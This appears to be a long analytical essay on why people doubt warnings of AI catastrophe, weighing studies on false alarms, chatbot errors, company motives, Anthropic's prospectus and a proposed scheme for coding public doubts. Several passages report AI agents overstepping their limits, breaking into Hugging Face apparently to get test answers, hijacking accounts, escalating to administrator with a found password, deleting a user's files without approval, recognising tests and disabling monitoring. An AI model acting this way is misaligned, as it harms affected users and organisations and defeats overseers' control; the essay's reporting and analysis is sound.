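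JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). In contrast to the first study, they found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Most people thought the warnings more accurate than they were. The first study probably deserves more weight because it used casualty figures, while this one relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour. But casualty figures can't show why people died. Together, the two studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but less than the fable implies.

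Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. They had advice from a computer aid, whose rate of false alarms differed between groups. Participants made the worst decisions when the rate was very high or very low, since an aid that hardly ever gives a false alarm will miss some freezing nights. Cutting the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the advice made participants more likely to follow it and improved their decisions.

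A single miss can discredit a flat warning that AI "will kill us", while a stated chance leaves room for the event not to happen. But a forecaster's "30% chance of frost" is meaningful because forecasters have issued thousands of such figures and frost has followed about 30% of the time. Hubinger's 10% has no such record behind it. Ball's complaint that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at it is fair, and it applies equally to a doubter who says "practically zero".

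The tornado figures also show that ignoring a source with many false alarms can be a mistake. When one warning in four is right, it makes sense to spend a few minutes in the cellar after each one.

### What people see when they use AI

For most people, the nearest thing to evidence about AI is the chatbot on their phone, and they have seen it make stupid mistakes. People who ask, "It can't count the mugs in a photo, and it's going to take over the world?" are basing their doubt on a correct observation.

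*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for such lapses with 544 new questions that a person can answer with common sense, based on errors that people had shared widely on social media. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

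The drop from 97% to 86% is about what small, scattered errors would produce. A system that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97^4). The same system therefore seems nearly perfect to an occasional user, while a heavy user sees it fail several times a day.

Some lapses are concentrated in particular kinds of task. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test involved visual perception, and giving the models longer to reason helped far less there than with text. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (Elorian, 2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the gaps, but three leading models answered no on all three attempts. Weak spots also appear in professional work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises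 OpenAI's figures on its own agents, which finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task.

Everyday evidence is biased in two ways, though. First, people rarely post screenshots of a chatbot answering a dull question correctly, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had tripped at least one model, so neither social media nor their test shows how often AI fails in general. Second, people's impressions depend on which AI they have used. Companies generally offer their strongest models to people who pay, and the smaller, faster models do much worse on consistency. In a group of 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared, scores ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%. Someone who tried a free chatbot a year ago and gave up is judging AI by a weak version of an old system. If METR's doubling time holds, the best models'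 time horizon has grown about tenfold since then.

An AI model's mistake on an easy task is also poor evidence that it will fail at hard ones. Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do, from its floor, the easiest thing it can get wrong. A person who can prove a hard theorem can nearly always count mugs, so the floor is a fair guide to the ceiling in people, but not in AI. Models of the same generation as those that misread the bookshelf have solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

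Whether an AI system's best performance or its reliability matters more depends on the catastrophe. If a system could break into a power grid on one attempt in fifty and could try again for a few pence, its best performance would matter more, because one success would be enough. A long, secret plan to take control might need hundreds of steps, all hidden from the people watching. A system that slips up on 3% of steps would get through a hundred without a slip only about 5% of the time. For this kind of catastrophe, the mistakes that users keep catching in chatbots are relevant, at least until slips become rarer or the system learns to correct them before anyone looks.

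## What company motives show

People who see a chatbot make simple mistakes, such as miscounting coffee mugs, may wonder why the company selling it warns that AI could end humanity. One answer is that the warning helps sell the chatbot. In a *Politico* poll, 26% of Americans said such warnings were marketing. They were accepting a version of the motive argument, the inference that a warning deserves less trust because the speaker gains from it.

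### What the warnings are supposed to gain

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that warnings of AI catastrophe work as advertising. Investors have bet enormous sums on AI and will profit only if people use it for nearly everything, so it has to seem immensely powerful, and nothing seems more powerful than a machine that could cause extinction. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. The same pitch works on shareholders, and when the article appeared in October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were looking towards a stock market listing. Serazio thinks the risks can be real even if the warnings are advertising, "intentional or not".

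Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a related complaint about academic critics in 2021. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about what its product can do but predicts harm instead of benefit. Such criticism brings the critic attention and perhaps a grant, and it makes the company's claims more credible. If Vinsel is right, even professors who own no shares in a company can help spread its marketing.

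Warning of danger can also help a company shape the rules it must follow. Amodei wants governments to require every leading developer to let in outside evaluators, which Anthropic has already promised to do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls Amodei's plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn gives this criticism some support. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes in the danger and thinks Anthropic's precautions inadequate, judged the bill not clearly better than nothing because it would have overridden so much state law (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei has since taken positions less convenient for his company. He writes in a later essay that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits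 (quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

Critics seldom mention recruitment, though Amodei is candid about it. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. The State of AI, an online publication, reports that Coxon joined for the company's reputation on safety. In an industry where a few hundred researchers are worth a great deal, this recruiting advantage is probably a bigger commercial benefit than any the warnings bring to email products.

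### Do warnings about the future hide present harm?

The most serious charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now, such as discrimination, deepfakes and false information. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, traces the history of the diversion. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, talking about future dangers so large that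 present ones look small and presenting themselves as the only people able to control their creations. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models. None of the executives who signed kept to it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised the companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed what worked.

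The story has weak points. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the March letter, so their failure to stop shows little about their motives. The Act became law in 2024 with rules on uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It also placed extra duties on developers of the most capable general models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done. In that case, worry about the future seems to have led to more regulation.

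Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI draws people's concern away from the harms it causes now. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were, how much they would matter, or all three, depending on the experiment.

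The doom headlines did raise fear of catastrophe. On a five-point scale, people who read them rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing one (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Those ratings should have fallen if attention were simply moving from present harms to catastrophe. Participants rated present harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

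The second experiment hinted that doom headlines divert concern from present harms, but the larger third experiment did not repeat the result. In the second, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which only just missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

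This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes. But a person filling in a rating scale can raise one worry without lowering another, while a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's claim is about politicians, and nobody has tested it nearly as well.

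*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the diversion argument into two steps. A critic has to establish that talk of extinction causes the hype and investment, and then that the hype keeps people from dealing with present harms. A simpler explanation for the first step is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and frightened people. On the second, the paper reasonably concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well be distracting from present harms. But they could do so just as well without mentioning extinction.

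### What a compromised warning is worth

Suppose the motive argument is right about a company's interests. How much the company's warning should count then depends on how much more likely the company is to issue it if the danger is real than if it isn't.

This example uses invented numbers. In 100 of 1,000 imaginary worlds like ours, the danger is real, so the starting belief is 10%. A firm that profits from alarm warns in 60 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 450 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 510 worlds with a warning, 60 are dangerous, so hearing the firm's warning should raise the belief to about 12%. A source with nothing to gain warns in 50 of the dangerous worlds and 90 of the safe ones, so hearing its warning should raise the belief to 50 ÷ 140, or about 36%.

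| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that gains from alarm warns | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| The same firm says nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8% |
| A firm that would warn equally often either way warns | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| An independent source warns | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |

The independent source in this table warns less often than the firm does when the danger is real, but its warnings are stronger evidence because it seldom warns when there is no danger. The third row shows the strongest version of the motive argument, in which a warning carries no information, and even there the listener's estimate stays at 10%. A compromised warning is weak evidence of danger or no evidence, but it isn't evidence of safety.

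Goldman listed experts' interests among the things a novice can check, but an interest alone doesn't determine how to classify a speaker. That also depends on whether the speaker would have made the same claim without that interest.

### Speakers with something to lose

If warnings about extinction helped sell technology, the leaders of the largest technology companies should be giving most of them. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, checked this in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Among their leaders, only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has perhaps gained more from AI than any other, compared AI to a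 microwave oven.

That is decent evidence against an industry-wide scheme. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that one or two young companies used the danger to stand out, since Nvidia sells chips to everybody and doesn't need a frightening reputation. Altman's record fits this narrower suspicion fairly well. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded, he said "we're heading towards the best world ever", and an essay he wrote the following year did not mention extinction. One reader commented that a person who exaggerated the danger to raise money, then dropped it when it became a nuisance, would have behaved this way. A person who had changed his mind would also have behaved this way. The newsletter's author guesses that Altman believed what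 he said in 2015, and quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had privately discussed the matter with colleagues and found the worry usually genuine.

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe have no company to promote. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, stayed out of the big technology firms and became a prominent voice on extinction risk in 2023. Hinton left Google that year, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Vinsel would point out that academics also gain from alarm, through grants, invitations and book sales. But a famous computer scientist who says AI will turn out fine can also expect invitations, and possibly better-paid consulting work.

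Coxon's case is the least complicated by financial interest. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares there vest after six. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he therefore left with none and said he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which was unlikely to raise the value of either. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which someone inventing a scandal would probably have left out.

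Hubinger's reply to Coxon is even harder to read as advertising. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and presumably has a lot to gain from the company's success. But he agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Serazio's theory explains why a firm would call its product dangerously powerful, but not why a senior employee would volunteer that the firm doesn't know how to control the next version.

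Still, one resignation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose AI is harmless, and each of a company's 5,000 employees has a one in a thousand chance of leaving with a public warning. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^5000, which is over 99%. The public would therefore be almost as likely to hear such a warning if AI were harmless as if it were dangerous. Companies known for caution also attract people who were already worried, so Coxon and Hubinger aren't two independent sources. Coxon's reported observations deserve more weight than his resignation. He told Mills that models recognising when researchers are testing them was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", a claim other people can check.

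### Reassurance pays too

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Coxon's warning spread. It told the press about its safeguards, as the headline of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* shows, and did not use the warning as publicity. One would expect this of a company that wants customers, regulators and pension funds to believe it has things under control.

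In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend), and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples in an unpublished version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

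The report's conclusion was probably true, but the case for it was poor. Someone who distrusted the report because of who wrote it would have been right to doubt the argument but probably wrong to dismiss the risk. Suspicion of motives can help readers notice a weak argument, but it can't show that the conclusion is false.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and to remove anything from it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Karpf doubts that such arrangements can produce independent judgement. He argues that evaluators who have desks at Anthropic and earn a fifth of the salary will sooner or later apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounts were fraudulent. If he is right that METR is biased towards Anthropic, its findings are weaker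 evidence than they seem where they agree with the company, but its criticism is stronger evidence, because a biased evaluator would have kept it mild.

A second pair of METR documents came out in November, and Anthropic was less relaxed about them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the heavily redacted report that Naam complained about. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible, since the evidence was about how to build AI faster. But the farmers lost trust in Sellafield over this kind of secrecy long before anyone could show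 what it had concealed.

OpenAI's interest in controlling information became public on October 9, when it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

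Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and a researcher with a good cause can still break a reasonable rule about secrets. If the researchers' account is accurate, the episode counts against the advertising theory, because a company that profited from alarm would have had little reason to object to staff talking to evaluators. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the public learned of a disagreement about safety only because it ended in dismissals.

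The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose a firm would declare its models safe in 80 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 810 of the 900 safe ones. A listener who hears the declaration should lower their belief in the danger from 10% to about 9% (80 ÷ 890).

### The calls to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer, and agents in OpenAI's tests had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. He writes that a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

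Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers let evaluators work inside their companies with the access an employee would have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek a deal with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which, to someone who already suspects him, comes close to admitting a commercial motive. A slowdown for everybody benefits whoever is ahead, and Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning.

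If one company stops and the others carry on, the world gains very little safety and loses whatever caution that company was exercising. Someone who believed this, and sincerely believed in the danger, would ask for an agreement and keep going until there was one. So would someone who wanted to keep a lead. The proposal is about equally likely from either, so it isn't evidence against his sincerity.

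The endorsements by Altman and Musk are slight evidence that the plan is more than a trick by the leader, since companies that are behind have less to gain from freezing the race. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), and Hassabis said that "the direction is correct" (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But the companies gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Grech noted five days after the essay that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since President Trump attacked it.

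Actions that cost a company money would be better evidence of its sincerity, and the record on those is mixed. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Less than two months after the essay, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as in the past, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered the finding alongside the essay. Amodei replies in his second essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

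Anthropic rejected a term that would have let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the term. The refusal shows that some principles can outweigh money at Anthropic, but the dispute wasn't about extinction, so it is weaker evidence of whether the company's warnings about extinction are honest.

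### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus that describes its business and risks. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. If warnings of extinction are a sales pitch, the prospectus is the place to look for them, because its purpose is to sell the company.

Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine that work. It also says a catastrophic accident might be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The risk section of its filing is 69,800 words long,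 compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

The length is a poor measure of alarm, since much of the section is about computing contracts, lawsuits and the quarrel with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), got the opposite impression from the headlines. He found that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both impressions can be right, because the filing is extraordinary compared with Meta's but mild compared with Hubinger's posts or Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

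This counts against the advertising theory, though not decisively. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, the part of the filing written to persuade. The founders describe AI as harnessing "cognition itself" and say that anything so powerful can do ill as well as good, a strong example of the link Serazio draws between danger and power.

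The State of AI argues that a warning in a prospectus means more than one on social media, because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there. That liability lends much more weight to statements of fact than to general warnings. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk, so its lawyers have every reason to list risks that nobody expects to happen. A general statement that AI might threaten humanity protects Anthropic and does it little harm. But Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. The company says it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Inventing a break-in would be securities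 fraud, and admitting a real one is embarrassing, so readers can give this disclosure a good deal of weight whatever they think of Anthropic's motives.

Another passage is hard to reconcile with the September essay, in which Amodei writes that AI systems building their successors must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, achieving this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

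Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public, which the law does not require. Investors were not put off. The Associated Press reported that the November offering was the largest on record and that the shares rose 17% on the first day. This fits Serazio's theory that danger sells, but it fits equally well the theory that investors don't read the risk disclosures.

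### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Some people take the motive argument further than Serazio does. They reason that anyone who truly thought a product might kill everyone would stop making it, so the companies don't believe their own warnings, and therefore there is nothing to fear.

The first step is doubtful, because people can have reasons to carry on with work they think dangerous. Amodei argues that if careful companies don't build the technology, authoritarian governments will. This argument serves his interests as head of an AI company, but plenty of people outside the industry find it plausible. The second step fails even if the first succeeds, just as a doctor's smoking may make us doubt the doctor but gives us no reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer.

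A company's warning would be evidence against danger if real danger made companies less likely to warn, as it did with tobacco. Suppose that AI is dangerous in 100 of 1,000 possible worlds, and that a firm warns in 30 of those and in 450 of the 900 safe ones. A warning then lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 30 ÷ 480, about 6%, which would still be an unacceptable risk for an aeroplane. Kayser-Bril's history of industries that hid what they knew may seem to support this argument, but a doubter who applied it to AI would have to explain why Coxon gave the same warning after giving up his shares in Anthropic, and why Bengio, who has none, gives it too.

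Karpf gives the sound version of the argument, which holds even if nobody is lying. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects to an industry writing its own rules and choosing its own inspectors, because that much money weakens good intentions. He wants a government that can impose fines to enforce the rules, as with banks. The case for government enforcement gets stronger as the danger from AI grows, so a person who says "I don't trust a word those companies say about AI" may be asking for the same thing as someone terrified of AI.

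## When gap analysis mislabels a reasonable doubt

Someone who says "I don't trust a word those companies say" may want strict AI laws or may think there is nothing to regulate. A coder comparing answers with a diagram of how AI could harm people can't tell which, because the diagram has no place for this remark. The coder also has a reason to look for mistakes, since a full gap analysis ends with a leaflet to correct them. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* points out that teams may begin by assuming that the public differs from the experts enough to need a leaflet, which isn't always true.

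Five questions can help a coder sort doubts before grading them. They combine points from the disputes over the Cumbrian farmers, expertise and expert agreement. The procedure doesn't come from a published study, and no research team has tried it.

### Five questions and five verdicts

Most doubts have a reason and a conclusion. In "They've been wrong before, so it won't happen", the reason is a record of failed predictions and the conclusion is a forecast. People often state only one of these, so the interviewer has to ask why they think so and what they expect to happen. Rethink Priorities, whose respondents wrote only brief comments, recommended interviews with follow-up questions for much the same reason.

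The coder then asks:

1. Is the remark about AI, about the people who talk about it, or about priorities?
2. Does the expert model cover it?
3. Is the relevant part of the model settled, so that specialists on both sides accept it and observations support it?
4. Does the person have experience that bears on it?
5. Does the conclusion go further than the grounds?

The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

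| Verdict | When it applies | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The remark, or the step from ground to conclusion, contradicts something settled | Corrects it and gives the evidence |
| Contested | The remark contradicts something that informed specialists dispute | Explains the dispute |
| Outside the model | The remark is a factual claim that the diagram has no place for | Investigates it separately before answering |
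| Sound ground with an overreaching conclusion | The ground is reasonable but supports less than the person infers | Grants the ground and questions the step |
| Difference of values | The person ranks or weighs things differently without disputing a fact | Leaves it alone |

An error is easy to confuse with an overreaching conclusion. An error conflicts with something people already know. "They've been wrong before, so it won't happen" overreaches because the record of predictions doesn't show whether a catastrophe will happen, but the conclusion may still turn out to be true.

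The team should use the question about experience to decide how carefully to check its own model before calling a claim false, not to decide whether the claim is true. Suppose the diagram assumes that staff can take over when an AI system stops working, but a call-centre worker says that nobody is left who could do the job. The team should ring some employers before marking the worker wrong. The ministry's advisers could have checked their advice about valley grass in the same way.

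### Seven doubts coded twice

Suppose the expert model used in the ordinary coding includes systems that evade shutdown, systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and the arrival of dangerous systems within about ten years.

| Doubt | Ordinary gap analysis | Verdict from the five questions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can switch it off" | Misconception | Contested | Specialists disagree about whether people could detect and stop a highly capable system |
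| "It is not conscious" | Misconception | Error | A system can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious |
| "It only does what it is told" | Misconception | Error, if "told" means "intended" | Researchers have seen systems pursue goals nobody intended |
| "They say it to sell it" | No code | Outside the model | The claim is about speakers, and only evidence about them can test it |
| "They have said this before" | No code | Sound ground with an overreaching conclusion | Past failures justify caution about dates but don't show that the danger is false |
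| "Other problems are more urgent" | No code, or a gap | Difference of values | The diagram of AI can't rank AI against war or climate change |
| "It is decades away" | Misconception | Contested | Specialists' forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century |

Ordinary coding classifies four of the doubts here as misconceptions, but only two count as errors under the five questions. The other two still need an answer, but not a correction.

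In the Rethink Priorities study, the single theme "control" covers both errors and reasonable doubts. One respondent wrote that AI "will only do as programed", which is an error. Another admitted to not fully understanding AI and did not see why the computer "cannot just be shut off". That is close to a question, and an honest reply would explain what specialists dispute.

Users of AI agents have begun to provide small-scale evidence about the off switch. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI. One category covers consequential actions that agents took without the user's approval, often before the user could interrupt. In one post, a user came back to the computer to find that an agent had deleted the entire home directory. The user could presumably have stopped it by returning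 sooner. Nobody has verified these stories, and losing files is far less serious than losing control of a country, but they suggest that an off switch does little good unless people know when to press it.

People who doubt AI catastrophe because they think AI isn't conscious may well be right about consciousness, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can be dangerous either way. A leaflet only has to explain that, and taking a side on consciousness would start an unnecessary argument.

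The claim that AI "only does what it is told" became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test. Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quotes two specialists who interpret the incident differently. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the system "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said that the system carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell".

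Both may be right, because a system can carry out its task in a way that nobody wanted. Someone who says "it only does what it is told" to stop a company blaming its software is making a fair point about responsibility, and a coder shouldn't mark it as an error. But the remark is not a good reason to feel safe. Detecting the agents' behaviour was also a problem. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that, according to researchers who reviewed the activity, OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face as early as May.

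When people rank problems, their answers sometimes include a forecast that the coder has to grade separately. One respondent in the Rethink Priorities study wrote that environmental change would "make us extinct way way sooner than AI" could begin to. Caring more about the climate than about AI is a matter of values, but expecting climate change to cause human extinction first is a doubtful factual claim.

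The claim "It is decades away" shows why an expert model needs a date. A doubter who said this in 2023 agreed with the typical specialist, since AI researchers' median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was then 2047. Progress since then has been faster than most forecasters expected, so the claim is much weaker now, though some informed people still defend it. People often add "so we needn't do anything yet," which goes too far in any year unless they have also considered how long precautions take.

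*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is an example of how a team can mistake disagreement for a mental block. The paper tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. It attributes the weakness to people's habit of avoiding thoughts of death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. It suggests that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

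But the same paper reports that both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. A reader unmoved by a message about catastrophe may agree with those experts, or may care more about a child than about humanity in general. A message test shows which theme moves people but not why another doesn't. The advice to talk about jobs and children may still be good for a campaign, since it doesn't depend on why the other message failed.

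Coders would often disagree about these verdicts. When two members of Rowe and colleagues' team independently checked the labels on 60 Reddit posts, they gave the same rating to about 72% of them, and they were only judging which harms a post described, which is easier than judging whether a claim is settled. A team that used the five questions would have to publish its rate of agreement and the remarks its coders disagreed about.

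### The same test for worried people

Gap analysis is good at catching misconceptions that lead people away from the experts' conclusion. *A "mental models" approach to the communication of subsurface hydrology and hazards* (Gibson, Stewart and colleagues, 2016) mentions a case from research on storing carbon dioxide underground. An expert described the stored gas as a "bubble", and some listeners were distressed because they imagined one that could burst at any time. The mistake was easy to notice because the experts thought the risk was lower than their audience did.

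Specialists who warn of AI catastrophe would be less likely to notice a mistake that makes AI sound frightening. Consider a person who says, "It'll be dangerous once it wakes up and starts to hate us." An ordinary coder might mark this as correct, because in the expert model, too, systems end up acting against people. Under the five questions it is an error, as is "it is not conscious", because both remarks make the danger depend on an inner life. Someone who holds this belief will watch for signs of anger and may be reassured by a polite, capable system that has quietly disabled its monitoring. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recognises that films have given people a distorted idea of what AI can do and where the danger lies.

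Another common remark among worried people is "Even the people who build it say it will kill us, so it will." Its ground is largely true, since some builders do say that it could. But like "they say it to sell it", it is a claim about the speakers, and it has the same weakness. What builders say is evidence of danger only to the extent that they would have said something else if AI were safe. The remark therefore has a sound ground but an overreaching conclusion. An ordinary coder would probably drop it or count it as agreement with the model, and the person would never learn that other builders think the opposite.

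A team can check itself for this bias by counting how many of its listed misconceptions make people less worried about AI and how many make them more worried. If they all make people less worried, the team probably hasn't looked for the mistakes that worried people make.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose 100 people respond to warnings about AI catastrophe by saying "they say it to sell it". Seventy mean that they would like to hear from somebody else, and 30 mean that there is no danger. These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real ones. A leaflet rebutting all 100 would try to correct 70 people who have made no mistake, while one agreeing with all 100 would encourage the other 30 to conclude from the sales motive that there is no danger, which doesn't follow.

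If the 70 people decide that the leaflet's writers don't listen, they may also ignore its useful parts. Such mistrust can last. In Cumbria, mistrust of central government outlived the contamination controls. The team also loses information, because it has treated a possibly correct suspicion about a company as a fault in the person who raised it.

Encouraging the 30 does little harm unless the danger is real, in which case the leaflet reduces support for precautions against something nobody could undo. One leaflet hardly changes that support, but a whole profession of communicators who politely agreed with everybody might.

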